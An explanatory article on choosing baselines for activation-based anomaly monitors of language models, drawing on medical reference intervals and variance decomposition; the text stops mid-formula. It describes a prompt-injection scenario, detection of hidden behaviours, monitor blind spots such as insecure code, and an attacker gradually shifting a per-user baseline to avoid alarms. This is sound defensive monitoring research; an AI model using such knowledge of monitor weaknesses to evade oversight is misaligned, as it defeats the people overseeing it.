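# Choosing the baseline for activation-based anomaly monitors

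## What an activation monitor measures and the four things it can compare with

An activation monitor is a program that reads a language model's internal activations while the model runs and outputs a score or an alarm. AI companies already use such monitors to catch misuse. Researchers also want to catch problems that nobody described in advance, so they build monitors that raise an alarm whenever activations look abnormal. The designer of such a monitor has to supply a description of normal activations, called a baseline, for comparison. The choice of baseline strongly affects which anomalies the monitor can detect.

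### Activations

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, the embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layers as sharing one running vector, the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the residual stream and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. This vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

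An activation is the vector that the model computes at a given layer and token position. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta used in many of the experiments, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so a text of 1,000 tokens yields 32,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each. Most monitors read only a small fraction of these, such as the activations from one middle or later layer at the last token or at every token.

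Activation monitors are attractive because they need little extra computation. The model has to compute its activations anyway, whereas a text monitor needs a second language model to read every input and output. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports a 0.6% loss of output speed with 64 simultaneous users when the activation monitor ran on one additional graphics processor. Google DeepMind's work in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) contributed to monitors that now run in public versions of the company's Gemini model.

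### Probes and anomaly detectors

Both of those monitors are supervised probes, which are small classifiers trained on labelled examples of good and bad behaviour. Kramár and colleagues describe building one by labelling texts as harmful or harmless, running them through the model, and saving the activations at a fixed middle layer. A logistic regression or a small neural network is then fitted to predict the label from the activations. In use, the probe runs on each new text, and a score above a threshold triggers an intervention. Alfano and colleagues trained theirs on more than a million labelled chunks of conversations in which a model used tools over many steps. It detected 93.1% of harmful chunks with a threshold that flagged at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor built on the language model Kimi K3.

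An anomaly detector uses no bad examples. Its builder gathers a reference set of normal activations, estimates a baseline from it, and gives each new activation an anomaly score, which measures how far it lies from that baseline. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe the difference as one between asking "is this safe?" and "is this something I've seen before?" The argument for asking the second question is that labels only cover harms that somebody has already collected, and attackers keep inventing new ones.

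### Measuring distance from normal

For a single number the usual anomaly score is the z-score:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here μ is the mean of the reference set and σ is its standard deviation, the typical spread around the mean. If the mean is 25 and the standard deviation is 3, a value of 28 has a z-score of 1.

An activation has thousands of coordinates, and they vary together. Checking them one at a time misses combinations that are odd even though every single value is ordinary. The Mahalanobis distance D deals with this by measuring distance in units of the reference set's own spread in each direction:

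D² = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)

Now x and μ are vectors, and S is the covariance matrix, a table with the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of coordinates elsewhere. With a single coordinate, D is the absolute value of the z-score.

Etherington (2019), in *Mahalanobis distances and ecological niche modelling*, has a two-dimensional case that is small enough to work by hand. An imaginary plant does best at 25 °C and 100 mm of rain. The standard deviations are 3 °C and 25 mm and the covariance is 60, which makes the correlation r = 60 / (3 × 25) = 0.8: where the plant grows, warmer places are usually wetter. Take two sites, both at 28 °C, one with 125 mm of rain and the other with 75 mm. Each is exactly one standard deviation away from the mean on both measurements, so z-scores taken separately give no reason to prefer either. With two variables the formula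 reduces to

D² = (z₁² − 2r·z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

- **Warm and wet** (z₁ = 1, z₂ = 1): D² = (1 − 1.6 + 1) / 0.36 = 1.11, so D = 1.05.
- **Warm and dry** (z₁ = 1, z₂ = −1): D² = (1 + 1.6 + 1) / 0.36 = 10, so D = 3.16.

If the data follow a normal distribution, about 57% of the plant's sites lie further out than the warm, wet one, and only 0.7% lie further out than the warm, dry one. Many activation monitors compute this same score, with coordinates of an activation in place of temperature and rainfall. The formula is the same for 4,096 coordinates as for two, but estimating a covariance matrix of that size takes far more examples.

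Some designers skip the covariances. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a "diagonal" version, which divides each coordinate's deviation by that coordinate's standard deviation and takes the length of the resulting vector. The paper applies this to the change in activation from one layer to the next, not to the activation itself. The rationale is that misbehaviour shows up most clearly in coordinates that hardly move on clean inputs, and dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies deviations in those coordinates. Without the covariances, though, the diagonal score can't distinguish the two sites in the plant example, because it is 1.41 for both.

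A raw distance also means little without the number of dimensions. Etherington points out that the squared distance, D², grows with the number of dimensions, and for normally distributed data its average equals that number. The distances of 50 to 100 that Feng and colleagues report as typical are roughly what a few thousand dimensions produce, so they are not alarming.

### Error rates

An activation monitor raises an alarm when its score exceeds a chosen threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of normal cases that raise an alarm, and the detection rate (also called recall or true-positive rate) is the share of anomalous cases that do. Lowering the threshold increases both rates, so a detection rate is nearly useless without its false-positive rate.

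AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a monitor's performance across all possible thresholds in one number. It is the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if three anomalous cases score 9, 6 and 4, and four normal cases score 5, 3, 2 and 1, there are twelve ways to pair an anomalous case with a normal one. The anomalous case scores higher in eleven of them, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Hanley and McNeil showed in 1982 that the area under the curve amounts to this kind of ranking test, as *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* recounts.

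AUROC is convenient for comparing methods because it does not depend on a specific operating point, as *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* notes, but it can also make them look better than they are. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) scored the responses of six language models by Mahalanobis distance from a large set of safe ones. On Llama-3-8B, the detector had a high AUROC of 0.913 but caught only 41% of the unsafe responses at a false-positive rate of 5%. Even at that rate, a service with a million normal requests a day would get 50,000 false alarms daily.

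In the same experiment, a supervised probe reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 on the five models with at least 8 billion parameters, compared with 0.84 to 0.91 for the Mahalanobis distance, which doesn't use labels. On Llama-3-8B, the probe's detection rate was 90.5% at the 5% setting. But the probe was trained on labelled unsafe examples, and an anomaly detector is meant for harms that have no such examples.

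### Anomalies and harms

A monitor that detects anomalies can flag harmless conversations and miss harmful ones, as Feng and colleagues found in one experiment. They trained a safety classifier, fitted a Mahalanobis baseline to the classifier's own activations on safe conversations, and added the two scores, with a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations. When they translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the combined monitor flagged 98.4% of them, while the classifier alone flagged none. The combined monitor flagged only 1.8% of conversations in which an assistant wrote insecure code.

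Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference set reduced the false alarms to 7.6% without changing average detection of the unsafe test sets. Swahili had been abnormal only relative to the original reference set. Insecure code is harder to fix, because its activations were evidently close enough to those of safe conversations for the monitor to miss it. Feng and colleagues suggest that this can happen because a model's internal representations can collapse distinctions that did not matter for its training data.

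### Abnormal reasons

Unusual text is a poor proxy for what a safety monitor should detect. In November 2022, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, in which a monitor flags an output when the model produced it for an abnormal reason, even if the output looks right.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the running example of a diamond in a vault, with cameras pointed at it and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. Normally the model predicts an image of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a robber swaps in a perfect-looking fake between two frames, the image stays the same, but the normal explanation, that light keeps reflecting off one stable arrangement of atoms, no longer applies. Christiano proposes finding the normal explanation on trusted cases, then testing whether it still accounts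 for each new prediction.

Let f(x) be a number that summarises the model's output on input x, with mean E[f] over the trusted cases. For a new input x*, we want to know how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] the normal reasons account for. The monitor should pass a strange input that the model handles in the usual way and flag an innocuous input that it handles in a strange way.

The plan lacked an adequate definition of "explanation", as ARC conceded. Experimenters have mostly used distance between activations instead. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two models to answer correctly when the prompt contained an "Alice-like" name and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a "Bob-like" one. Their detectors had trusted examples only of prompts with Alice-like names. Christiano cares about the cases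 where a faulty rule still gives the right answer. On such questions, one detector reached a mean AUROC of 0.926 with Mistral 7B, but only 0.806 with Llama 3.1 8B.

These figures need some discounting. The detector also used the unlabelled test data as a batch, which a monitor judging each request as it arrives cannot do. It may also have picked up on the type of name rather than the faulty reasoning. When EleutherAI, the research group behind the study, replaced a single pair of names with a larger set, detection became much harder on many tasks. No detector the group tried worked across all models and tasks. It also tried methods closer to Christiano's idea, which estimate how parts of the network affect the output, but none consistently beat detectors that look only at activations. So in practice an "abnormal reason" still means an activation far from some baseline, and the monitor's designer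 still has to choose which one.

### Four baselines for one activation

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to repair a function that misreads dates. The assistant opens a web page of documentation. Somebody has planted an instruction in the page for any AI system reading it to send the project's passwords to an outside address. Security researchers call this a prompt injection. The assistant's reply may still contain a correct repair. The monitor reads one activation, at a middle layer, just after the last token of the page. It can compare that activation with four kinds of thing.

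**A population-wide baseline** describes all normal traffic together, including recipes, homework, translations and code. The monitor measures how far an activation lies from what is typical of that traffic. The builder needs a large pool of traffic that is safe to treat as normal, but doesn't need records of who sent each request or why. Chen and colleagues used about 206,000 safe examples per model.

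**A per-task baseline** describes one kind of work. Here the monitor compares the session with others in which a coding assistant read documentation, so neither code nor web pages count as unusual in themselves. The operator needs enough normal examples of every task and a way to sort them. If the operator knows which product or tool each request came from, those labels are enough. Otherwise, a clustering algorithm can group similar examples. Chen and colleagues clustered features extracted from activations and scored each new case by its distance from the centre of the nearest cluster.

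A **per-user baseline** comes from the same developer's earlier activity. If she mostly works on date handling and often sends the assistant to documentation pages, both are normal for her, even if they are unusual for other users. The operator has to store her activations, or at least their running mean and spread, under her account, and a new user has no history to compare with. A **per-conversation baseline** uses only the earlier turns of the current conversation. It needs no long-term storage, but it isn't available on the first turn.

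**A per-input baseline** does away with other people's traffic and with the developer's past, and compares the activation with a counterpart of the same input. One counterpart is the input's own prefix, the text up to some earlier point. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, record the activation when the model has read only the user's request, record it again after the outside text, and subtract:

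Δ = activation(request + page) − activation(request)

The subtraction is meant to remove what the developer asked for and leave what the page added. Another counterpart is a reworded version of the request or the page, which should produce roughly the same activation if only the meaning matters. A third is the same text run through another model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes training a reference model to reproduce the monitored model's activations on harmless text. The difference between the two models' activations should then stay near zero on ordinary prompts and grow when the monitored model carries out a hidden behaviour that the harmless text never triggered.

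All of these require extra computation, because the counterpart needs activations of its own. They also still require examples to establish how much change is normal, since even a harmless page changes the activation. Abdelnabi and colleagues trained a classifier on the differences, using labelled pages, some clean and some with planted instructions. Their monitor is therefore a supervised probe that uses a per-input baseline. An anomaly detector could use the same kind of differences from clean pages alone.

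## How medical laboratories choose between a population's range and a patient's own

Medical laboratories have weighed population-wide baselines against personal ones since at least the 1970s. A doctor can compare a blood result with a reference interval, the range that holds the central 95% of results from a healthy reference group, or with the same patient's earlier results. An activation monitor can likewise use a population-wide or a per-user baseline. Separate intervals for men and women resemble per-task baselines. The statistics are easier to follow in medicine because each test yields a single number.

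### Making a reference interval

Many of the rules come from one guideline, *Defining, Establishing, and Verifying Reference Intervals in the Clinical Laboratory*, which Horowitz (2010) wrote with eight colleagues for the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI). CLSI reaffirmed it without changes in 2020.

A laboratory first has to decide who counts as healthy, and CLSI (2010) acknowledges that health has no universal definition. The laboratory writes down its criteria, gives volunteers a questionnaire, and excludes people for reasons such as recent illness, prescription drugs or pregnancy. It can also use some of these traits to divide volunteers into groups. For example, a laboratory that serves an obstetrics practice might recruit pregnant women and set a separate reference interval for each trimester.

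It is cheaper to take results from a hospital database and remove the sick patients statistically. CLSI calls reference intervals made this way "rough estimates at best", because the assumption that most of the data come from healthy people may be wrong.

The laboratory then sorts the results and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as its limits. This fixes the false-positive rate in advance at 5%, the share of healthy people whose results will fall outside the limits.

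To tell the 2.5th percentile from the 5th, a laboratory needs at least 100/2.5 − 1 = 39 people. But with 39 people, the limits are the lowest and highest results, so one unusual result can move a limit. CLSI therefore recommends at least 120 people. The limits are then the third-lowest and third-highest results, and the laboratory can calculate a 90% confidence interval for each.

Even with 120 people, the limits of a reference interval are quite uncertain. In CLSI's worked example, the interval for the liver enzyme ALT in men was 10 to 55 units per litre, but the 90% confidence interval for the upper limit ran from 51 to 69. That confidence interval is 40% as wide as the reference interval, and the statisticians Harris and Boyd recommend less than 20%. For very skewed results, CLSI mentions a proposal to recruit up to 700 people. In practice, most laboratories borrow an interval from elsewhere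 instead of estimating one, and CLSI would like them at least to check it on 20 healthy people of their own.

### When to split the interval

Each subgroup with its own interval needs its own 120 people, so splitting is expensive. Statistical significance is a poor reason to do it, because with enough people even a trivial difference becomes significant. Harris and Boyd proposed a test that allows for this. It divides the difference between the two subgroup means by its standard error and compares the result with a critical value that grows with the sample:

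z = |mean₁ − mean₂| / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

z* = 3 × √((n₁ + n₂)/240)

Here s is a subgroup's standard deviation and n is its size. They recommend splitting if z exceeds z*, or if one subgroup's standard deviation is more than 1.5 times the other's. Even when the means are equal, a shared interval will flag too many healthy people in the more variable subgroup and too few in the other.

CLSI applies the test to calcium levels in 120 male and 120 female medical students. The mean was 9.80 mg/dL in the men and 9.57 in the women, which gives z = 5.94. This exceeds the critical value of 3, so the test favours separate intervals for men and women. But an older rule requires the difference in means to be at least 25% of the width of the combined interval (9.1 to 10.3 mg/dL), and here it is only 19%.

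Harris and Boyd also suggest checking what share of each subgroup falls outside a shared limit. The intended share is 2.5% on each side, and they consider more than 4% a problem. The highest share in the calcium data is 3.3%, with 4 of the 120 women below the shared lower limit. CLSI accepts a single interval for calcium, partly because the difference between the sexes may be no larger than the measurement's imprecision. For ALT it favours separate intervals, 6 to 46 for women and 10 to 55 for men, so a result of 50 is high for a woman but normal for a man.

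The critical value matters more in large studies. *Genotype-specific reference interval of haptoglobin tests in a Chinese population* found a difference in haptoglobin, a blood protein, between 532 women and 663 men (p < 0.001). However, the z value was 4.12, below the critical value of 6.69 for that many people, so the researchers kept one interval for both sexes.

### The index of individuality

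Splitting by sex or age still leaves differences between individuals. In 1974 Eugene Harris proposed a ratio for judging how much these matter, the index of individuality:

index = √(CVA² + CVI²) / CVG

Each CV is a coefficient of variation, a standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. CVA is analytical variation, the scatter from measuring the same sample repeatedly. CVI is the variation within one person over time, around a level called the person's set point. CVG is the variation between people's set points.

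Iron has a high index. Westgard QC's *Biological Variation Data for setting Quality Specifications* lists serum iron in six daily samples from each of four healthy people. One person's level ranged from 8 to 22 µmol/L and another's from 9 to 27, but the four averages ranged only from about 15 to 20, so knowing whose blood it is helps little in interpreting a result. Creatinine, a waste product that doctors use to judge kidney function, has a low index because it fluctuates little within each person, around a level that differs from person to person.

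Røys, Viste and colleagues (2025), in *A Parametric Empirical Bayes Approach to Personalized Reference Intervals*, give variation figures from 30 healthy volunteers who had blood taken weekly for ten weeks:

- **Creatinine:** √(3.0² + 4.4²) / 16.0 = 0.33
- **11-deoxycortisol**, a steroid hormone, in men: √(5.3² + 50.0²) / 33.5 = 1.50

By convention, an index below 0.6 favours personal baselines and one above 1.4 favours the population's interval. If the index is I and results follow a normal distribution, a person's own range is I/√(1 + I²) times as wide as the population's. That makes it 51% as wide at an index of 0.6 and 81% as wide at 1.4. An index from a small study can be very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the hormone's CVG runs from 20 to 63, and that uncertainty alone means the index could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.5.

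Veterinary papers invert the formula. Flatland, Baral and Freeman (2020), in *Current and emerging concepts in biological and analytical variation*, divide CVG by √(CVI² + CVA²), so values above 1.67 mean high individuality and values below 0.7 mean low. Creatinine's 0.33 becomes 3.0, and anyone who applied the human cut-offs would wrongly conclude that creatinine has low individuality. Another variant leaves out CVA, and Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Perspective and consideration in the application of personalized reference intervals*, report that this version is more common in human medicine.

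### Is the index misleading?

*The index of individuality is often a misinterpreted quantity characteristic* (1999) disputes the conventional reading of the index. It argues that the index does not affect how many sick people a population's range detects if illness shifts everyone's value by the same absolute amount and the laboratory takes one sample.

If an illness raises every result by two population standard deviations, 52% of sick people exceed the upper limit, which lies 1.96 standard deviations above the healthy mean. Results vary both within and between people, but this calculation depends only on the total variation.

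The index can still help in choosing a baseline. The table compares detection rates for two kinds of illness, assuming normal distributions and a set point that the laboratory knows exactly. "Within-person" spread includes measurement error.

| Illness raises the result by | Index | Above the population's upper limit | Above the patient's own upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 population standard deviations | 0.33 | 52% | nearly 100% |
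| 2 population standard deviations | 1.5 | 52% | 67% |
| 3 within-person standard deviations | 0.33 | 16% | 85% |
| 3 within-person standard deviations | 1.5 | 70% | 85% |

For the fixed shift, the index doesn't affect how well the population's interval works, but it strongly affects how much a personal baseline adds. If the illness shifts people in proportion to their own normal fluctuation, the conventional advice is right, and the population's interval works poorly when the index is low. Which case an illness is closer to has to be tested empirically and can't be determined from the index.

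The 1999 paper also points out that the index matters when a laboratory repeats a test to confirm an abnormal result. With a very low index, the repeat is close to the first result and adds no information. With a high index, repeating the test removes false positives but also loses true positives. On the same normal model, a healthy person whose first result was above the upper limit has roughly a 60% chance of exceeding it again at an index of 0.33 and about a 10% chance at 1.5. So for low-index tests like creatinine, a population's interval keeps flagging the same healthy people.

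### Comparing a result with the previous one

The simplest personal baseline is the patient's last result. Each of two results from a healthy person has a variance of CVA² + CVI². If the fluctuations are independent, the variance of the difference is the sum, 2 × (CVA² + CVI²), and 95% of differences fall within 1.96 standard deviations of zero. This gives the reference change value (RCV), the smallest percentage change that counts as abnormal:

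RCV = 1.96 × √2 × √(CVA² + CVI²)

*Personalized Reference Intervals in Laboratory Medicine* (Coşkun, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) describes a patient whose creatinine results were 1.01, 0.91 and 0.97 mg/dL, compared with a population interval of 0.70 to 1.30 mg/dL. Using the paper's figures of 4.5% for within-person biological variation (CVI) and 2.42% for analytical variation (CVA), the reference change value (RCV) is 1.96 × √2 × √(4.5² + 2.42²) = 14.2%.

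The patient's next result was an unremarkable 1.00. If it had been 1.20, a doctor who looked only at the population's interval would have called it normal, but it would have been 24% higher than the previous result, well over the 14.2% that ordinary variation explains. A rise that large could be an early sign of kidney trouble.

Comparing each result only with the one before it can miss a gradual change. Three successive rises of 12% would take this patient from 0.97 to 1.36, above the population's upper limit, without any single rise exceeding the RCV.

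### A range for one patient

With several earlier results, a laboratory can use their average. The average of n results has a variance of (CVA² + CVI²)/n, and the new result adds its own variance. Coşkun and colleagues therefore set the patient's range at the average plus or minus this percentage of it:

1.96 × √((n + 1)/n) × √(CVA² + CVI²)

With n = 1, this is the reference change value (RCV). With the patient's first three results, it is 11.6%, which gives a range of 0.85 to 1.07. That range is a little over a third as wide as the population's.

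A longer history narrows the range surprisingly little. The factor √((n + 1)/n) falls from 1.41 with one earlier result to 1.15 with three and 1.05 with ten. It never falls below 1, because the new result would fluctuate even if the laboratory knew the set point exactly. Coşkun and colleagues recommend at least three earlier results.

They tested the method on records of more than 200,000 people from a check-up clinic in Istanbul, selecting 784 adults who had at least ten results for one or more of 27 common measurements. The number of people per measurement ranged from 22 for potassium to 567 for creatinine. After ten results, the average personal range for creatinine was about a third as wide as the population's. For basophils, a type of white blood cell, it was 9% as wide. For chloride it was 96 to 97% as wide, so using a personal range adds almost nothing.

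Most personal ranges lay inside the population range, partly because the researchers had excluded people with results outside it. They also excluded people with relevant diseases, so the study can't show whether the narrower personal ranges detect disease.

The method takes only the set point from the patient and takes CVI from published studies of other people. Estimating the fluctuation from the patient's own results needs more data. Hu and colleagues tried it with three earlier check-ups of one 33-year-old woman. For five of ten blood counts, the range was wider than the population's, and for monocytes, a type of white blood cell, it ran from −0.1 to 0.7 billion per litre. Her three basophil results were identical, so the RCV was zero.

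### Moving gradually from the population to the patient

A laboratory doesn't have to choose one baseline and then switch. Parametric empirical Bayes, which McIntosh and Urban proposed for cancer screening in 2003, starts from the population's interval and gives the patient's own results more weight as they accumulate. Røys and colleagues applied it to nine blood tests. The patient's expected next result is

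expected = μ + Bₙ × (x̄ − μ)

Bₙ = σG² / (σG² + σI²/n)

where μ is the population mean, x̄ is the average of the patient's n earlier results, σG² is the variance between people, and σI² is the variance within a person. Bₙ is the shrinkage factor. It lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much of the patient's deviation from the population mean to believe. An unusually high result is likely to be partly chance, so the next one will probably be closer to the mean. The RCV ignores this regression toward the mean.

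If σI² includes measurement error, the shrinkage factor depends only on the number of results and the index of individuality I:

Bₙ = n / (n + I²)

For creatinine, with an index of 0.33, a single earlier result gives B₁ = 0.90, so the laboratory can use that result as the patient's level with almost no adjustment. For 11-deoxycortisol, with an index of 1.5, B₁ is 0.31, and ten results raise it only to 0.82.

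The laboratory flags a new result if

|new result − expected| > 1.96 × √(1 − B₁Bₙ) × σpop

where σpop is the population's standard deviation, √(σG² + σI²). With no history, Bₙ is 0 and the rule reduces to the population's interval. With a very long history, Bₙ approaches 1 and the rule becomes 1.96 within-person standard deviations around the patient's own average.

Røys and colleagues tested the rule on the 30 healthy volunteers. They estimated its parameters once from routine hospital records of 1,986 to 185,488 patients per test and once from the volunteers' own study. A well-calibrated range should flag about 5% of healthy results.

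| Test | Routine records: population range | Routine records: personal range | Volunteer study: population range | Volunteer study: personal range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albumin | 4.7% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 5.0% |
| Phosphate | 5.4% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Cortisone (men) | 7.1% | 3.9% | 7.1% | 5.5% |
| Cortisol (men) | 3.9% | 3.1% | 11.7% | 16.4% |
| 17-hydroxyprogesterone (men) | 0.0% | 5.5% | 17.3% | 9.4% |

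The target flag rate was 5%. For albumin, the rate fell from 4.7% to 0.3%. A personal range that flags only one result in 298 is too wide for these people and will miss changes that a properly calibrated one would catch. Røys and colleagues suspect that routine records contain more variation than the carefully timed samples of the study. For the hormone 17-hydroxyprogesterone, the rate rose from 0% to 5.5%, which is close to the target.

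The method assumes that everyone's results fluctuate by the same amount, and the cortisol data show that this assumption can fail. The researchers had to exclude 7 of 14 men before the remaining men's fluctuations were similar enough to yield a common CVI. When they applied the resulting range to all the men, 16.4% of healthy results fell outside it. Røys and colleagues also tested the parameters from the volunteer study on the same people who had supplied them, which made the test easier to pass.

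### What a narrower range proves about disease

All the flag rates in the table are false-positive rates, because everyone tested was healthy. Coskun (2024) points out in *Diagnosis Based on Population Data versus Personalized Data* that reference intervals concern a test's false-positive rate, not its detection rate.

If two ranges have the same false-positive rate, the narrower one will catch a shift of a given size more often, provided it is centred on the patient's true set point. But a narrower range is not evidence that a disease shifts the test result at all, that the shift comes early enough to be useful, or that treating the patient sooner helps.

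Direct evidence on these points is thin. Hu and colleagues followed the same woman through a second coronavirus infection. Her personal ranges flagged 22 of 110 results, the RCV flagged 25, and the population's intervals flagged 2. A 5% false-positive rate would have produced only five or six flags if she had been healthy throughout, so her personal ranges probably detected some real changes. However, nobody checked independently which flags reflected the infection. Røys and colleagues cite cancer-screening studies in which empirical Bayes ranges found tumours earlier than fixed cut-offs did. But Aarsand (2025) said in *Utilizing the stability of individual homeostatic setpoints over time* that evidence of better outcomes for patients was still lacking.

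A personal range can also fail to reveal a long-standing illness. Someone with undiagnosed diabetes may have had high glucose for years, and a range built from those years will treat it as normal. This is contamination, the presence of the anomaly in the reference set. Even a steady level can be a bad sign, which only a comparison with other people will reveal. Aarsand describes a study of more than 12,000 outpatients by Foy and colleagues, which found that people's blood-count set points were stable over 20 years and that the risk of dying within ten years varied with the set point. Hu and colleagues recommend using the population's interval and the personal range together.

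### What carries over to activations

An operator can compute the same ratio of within-user to between-user variation on activations to judge whether per-user baselines are worth building. Shrinkage also applies to activations, and it gives a new user a usable baseline before any history exists. An operator could also estimate the spread from other people, as laboratories do, by taking a baseline's mean from the user and its covariance matrix from everyone. Users who vary more than average would then get too many false alarms, as the men did with cortisol.

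The rules for splitting are useful for per-task baselines. Across millions of conversations, almost any two tasks will differ significantly, so statistical significance can't tell us whether to separate them. It makes more sense to check how often a shared baseline flags normal examples of each task, as Harris and Boyd do with their 4% limit.

Laboratory sample sizes don't carry over to activation monitors. A laboratory needs 120 people to set the upper and lower limits for one measurement, whereas the covariance matrix for an activation of 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Repeating the measurement doesn't help either, because a model given the same tokens again computes nearly the same activations. There is hardly any analytical variation to average out, and a false alarm will recur.

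Personal ranges also depend on a steady state, which laboratories work to create. Røys and colleagues took the volunteers' blood on the same weekday each week, between 8 and 10 in the morning. Nobody controls a user's work like that, so a developer who usually fixes date functions may ask for help with a cover letter the next day. An attacker, unlike most patients, also has a reason to manipulate their own baseline, and could shift it in steps too small to raise an alarm, like the three 12% rises in creatinine.

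## Measuring where normal variation comes from, and which anomalies each baseline misses

A narrow baseline helps only if it removes normal variation that would otherwise hide an anomaly. A per-task baseline, for example, removes the differences between tasks, so how much it helps depends on how much activations vary from one task to another. An operator can measure that variation on logged traffic before building any monitor.

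### Splitting a score into parts

The split is easiest with one signed number per activation, such as a single coordinate or the activation's projection onto a fixed direction. A Mahalanobis distance is unsuitable, because it is already relative to a baseline and doesn't distinguish high from low. The number is a sum:

score = grand mean + task + user + content + run

The grand mean is the average over all normal traffic. The task part is a task's average minus the grand mean, and the user part is one user's average on that task minus the task's average. The content part is specific to one input. The run part is whatever changes when the same input goes through the model again. A monitor that reads every token may also need a part for token position. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) similarly separates position from context.

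If the parts are independent, their variances add:

σ²(total) = σ²(task) + σ²(user) + σ²(content) + σ²(run)

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes similar assumptions about scores that language models assign, but allows for interactions between pairs of factors. Models of activations may need interaction terms too. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), Yan, Yang and Zhong trained small models on artificial tasks and split the variance of their activations by source. By the end of a sequence, the task and the latest token together explained more than 91% of the variance. But in the last layer of one model, about half of the explained variance came from their interaction. The same token moved the activation differently in different tasks, so adding separate task and token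 effects would describe that layer poorly.

### Estimating the parts from logged traffic

Medical laboratories use a nested analysis of variance (ANOVA) to separate measurement error from variation within and between people. In a nested analysis, each level sits inside the next. For an activation monitor, the levels are runs within inputs, inputs within users, and users within tasks.

Suppose the operator samples b users for every task and c inputs from each user, and runs each input r times. The analysis computes a mean square (MS) for each level:

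- MS(run) is the average variance among runs of the same input.
- MS(content) is r times the variance among the input averages of one user.
- MS(user) is r × c times the variance among the user averages within one task.
- MS(task) is r × c × b times the variance among the task averages.

Each average still contains some variation from the levels below, so the next step subtracts it:

σ²(run) = MS(run)

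σ²(content) = (MS(content) − MS(run)) / r

σ²(user) = (MS(user) − MS(content)) / (r × c)

σ²(task) = (MS(task) − MS(user)) / (r × c × b)

With invented mean squares of 0.25, 1.75, 21.75 and 1,621.75, and r = 2, c = 10 and b = 20, the four variances are 0.25, 0.75, 1 and 4.

Logs usually hold only one run of each input. Run-to-run variation then can't be separated and is counted in the level above, as *Brittlebench* (2026) notes for its own tests. This doesn't affect population-wide, per-task or per-user baselines, which need only the sum of content and run variation. A per-input baseline needs the run variation alone, so the operator has to rerun a sample of inputs. Two runs of each are enough. If d is the difference between the two scores and N is the number of pairs, the run variance is Σd²/(2N), the formula that *The Biological Variation of N-Terminal Pro-Brain Natriuretic Peptide in Postmenopausal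 Women* applies to duplicate blood measurements.

The run part is close to zero for a monitor that reads prompts but can be substantial for one that reads replies. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) changed the batch size, the number of inputs processed together, which alters how the hardware rounds numbers. In a common 16-bit format, the activation at the last prompt token moved by about 0.5% to 1.3% of its length in the three models tested. In generated text, the same rounding can change which token the model picks when two are nearly equally likely. By the twentieth generated token, the two runs were on different tokens in 25% of cases, even though the models always chose the most likely token.

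Real traffic is also lopsided, with thousands of inputs from some users and two from others. A mixed-effects model estimates the same variances and copes with this. In the notation of lme4, a package for the statistics language R, a nested version is

`score ~ 1 + (1|task) + (1|task:user) + (1|task:user:input)`

and the leftover variance is the run part. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, fitted a model of this type to simulated ratings. It matched the ANOVA to three decimals on balanced data, and deleting 3% of the ratings changed no variance by more than 0.001.

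More traffic doesn't make up for having few tasks when you estimate the variance between tasks. Kishore's data contained 7,200 ratings but only three rating models, and the estimated variance between models was 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. An operator who sorts millions of requests into five tasks will have a similarly imprecise estimate.

Díaz-Garzón Marco, Fernández-Calle and Ricós (2020), in *Models to estimate biological variation components and interpretation of serial results*, warn against removing outliers too zealously, because some of them are valid results. Removing valid outliers from a monitor's baseline sample would make the baseline too narrow and cause false alarms. A property that never varies in the sample is a worse problem, because any later change in it will look abnormal. In one dataset that Johnston and colleagues used, the correct answer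 was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard test questions. A detector fitted to the easy questions had almost no way to learn that "false" was normal.

### A worked example

Take the invented variances from above: 4 for task, 1 for user, 0.75 for content and 0.25 for run. An anomaly adds 3 to the score of one session. The monitor raises an alarm only for high scores, with a false-positive rate of 1%, which puts the threshold 2.326 standard deviations above the baseline's mean. Assume that every part follows a normal distribution and that the operator knows all the means and variances exactly. If σ is the standard deviation that remains after the baseline has removed its share, then

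detection rate = Φ(3/σ − 2.326)

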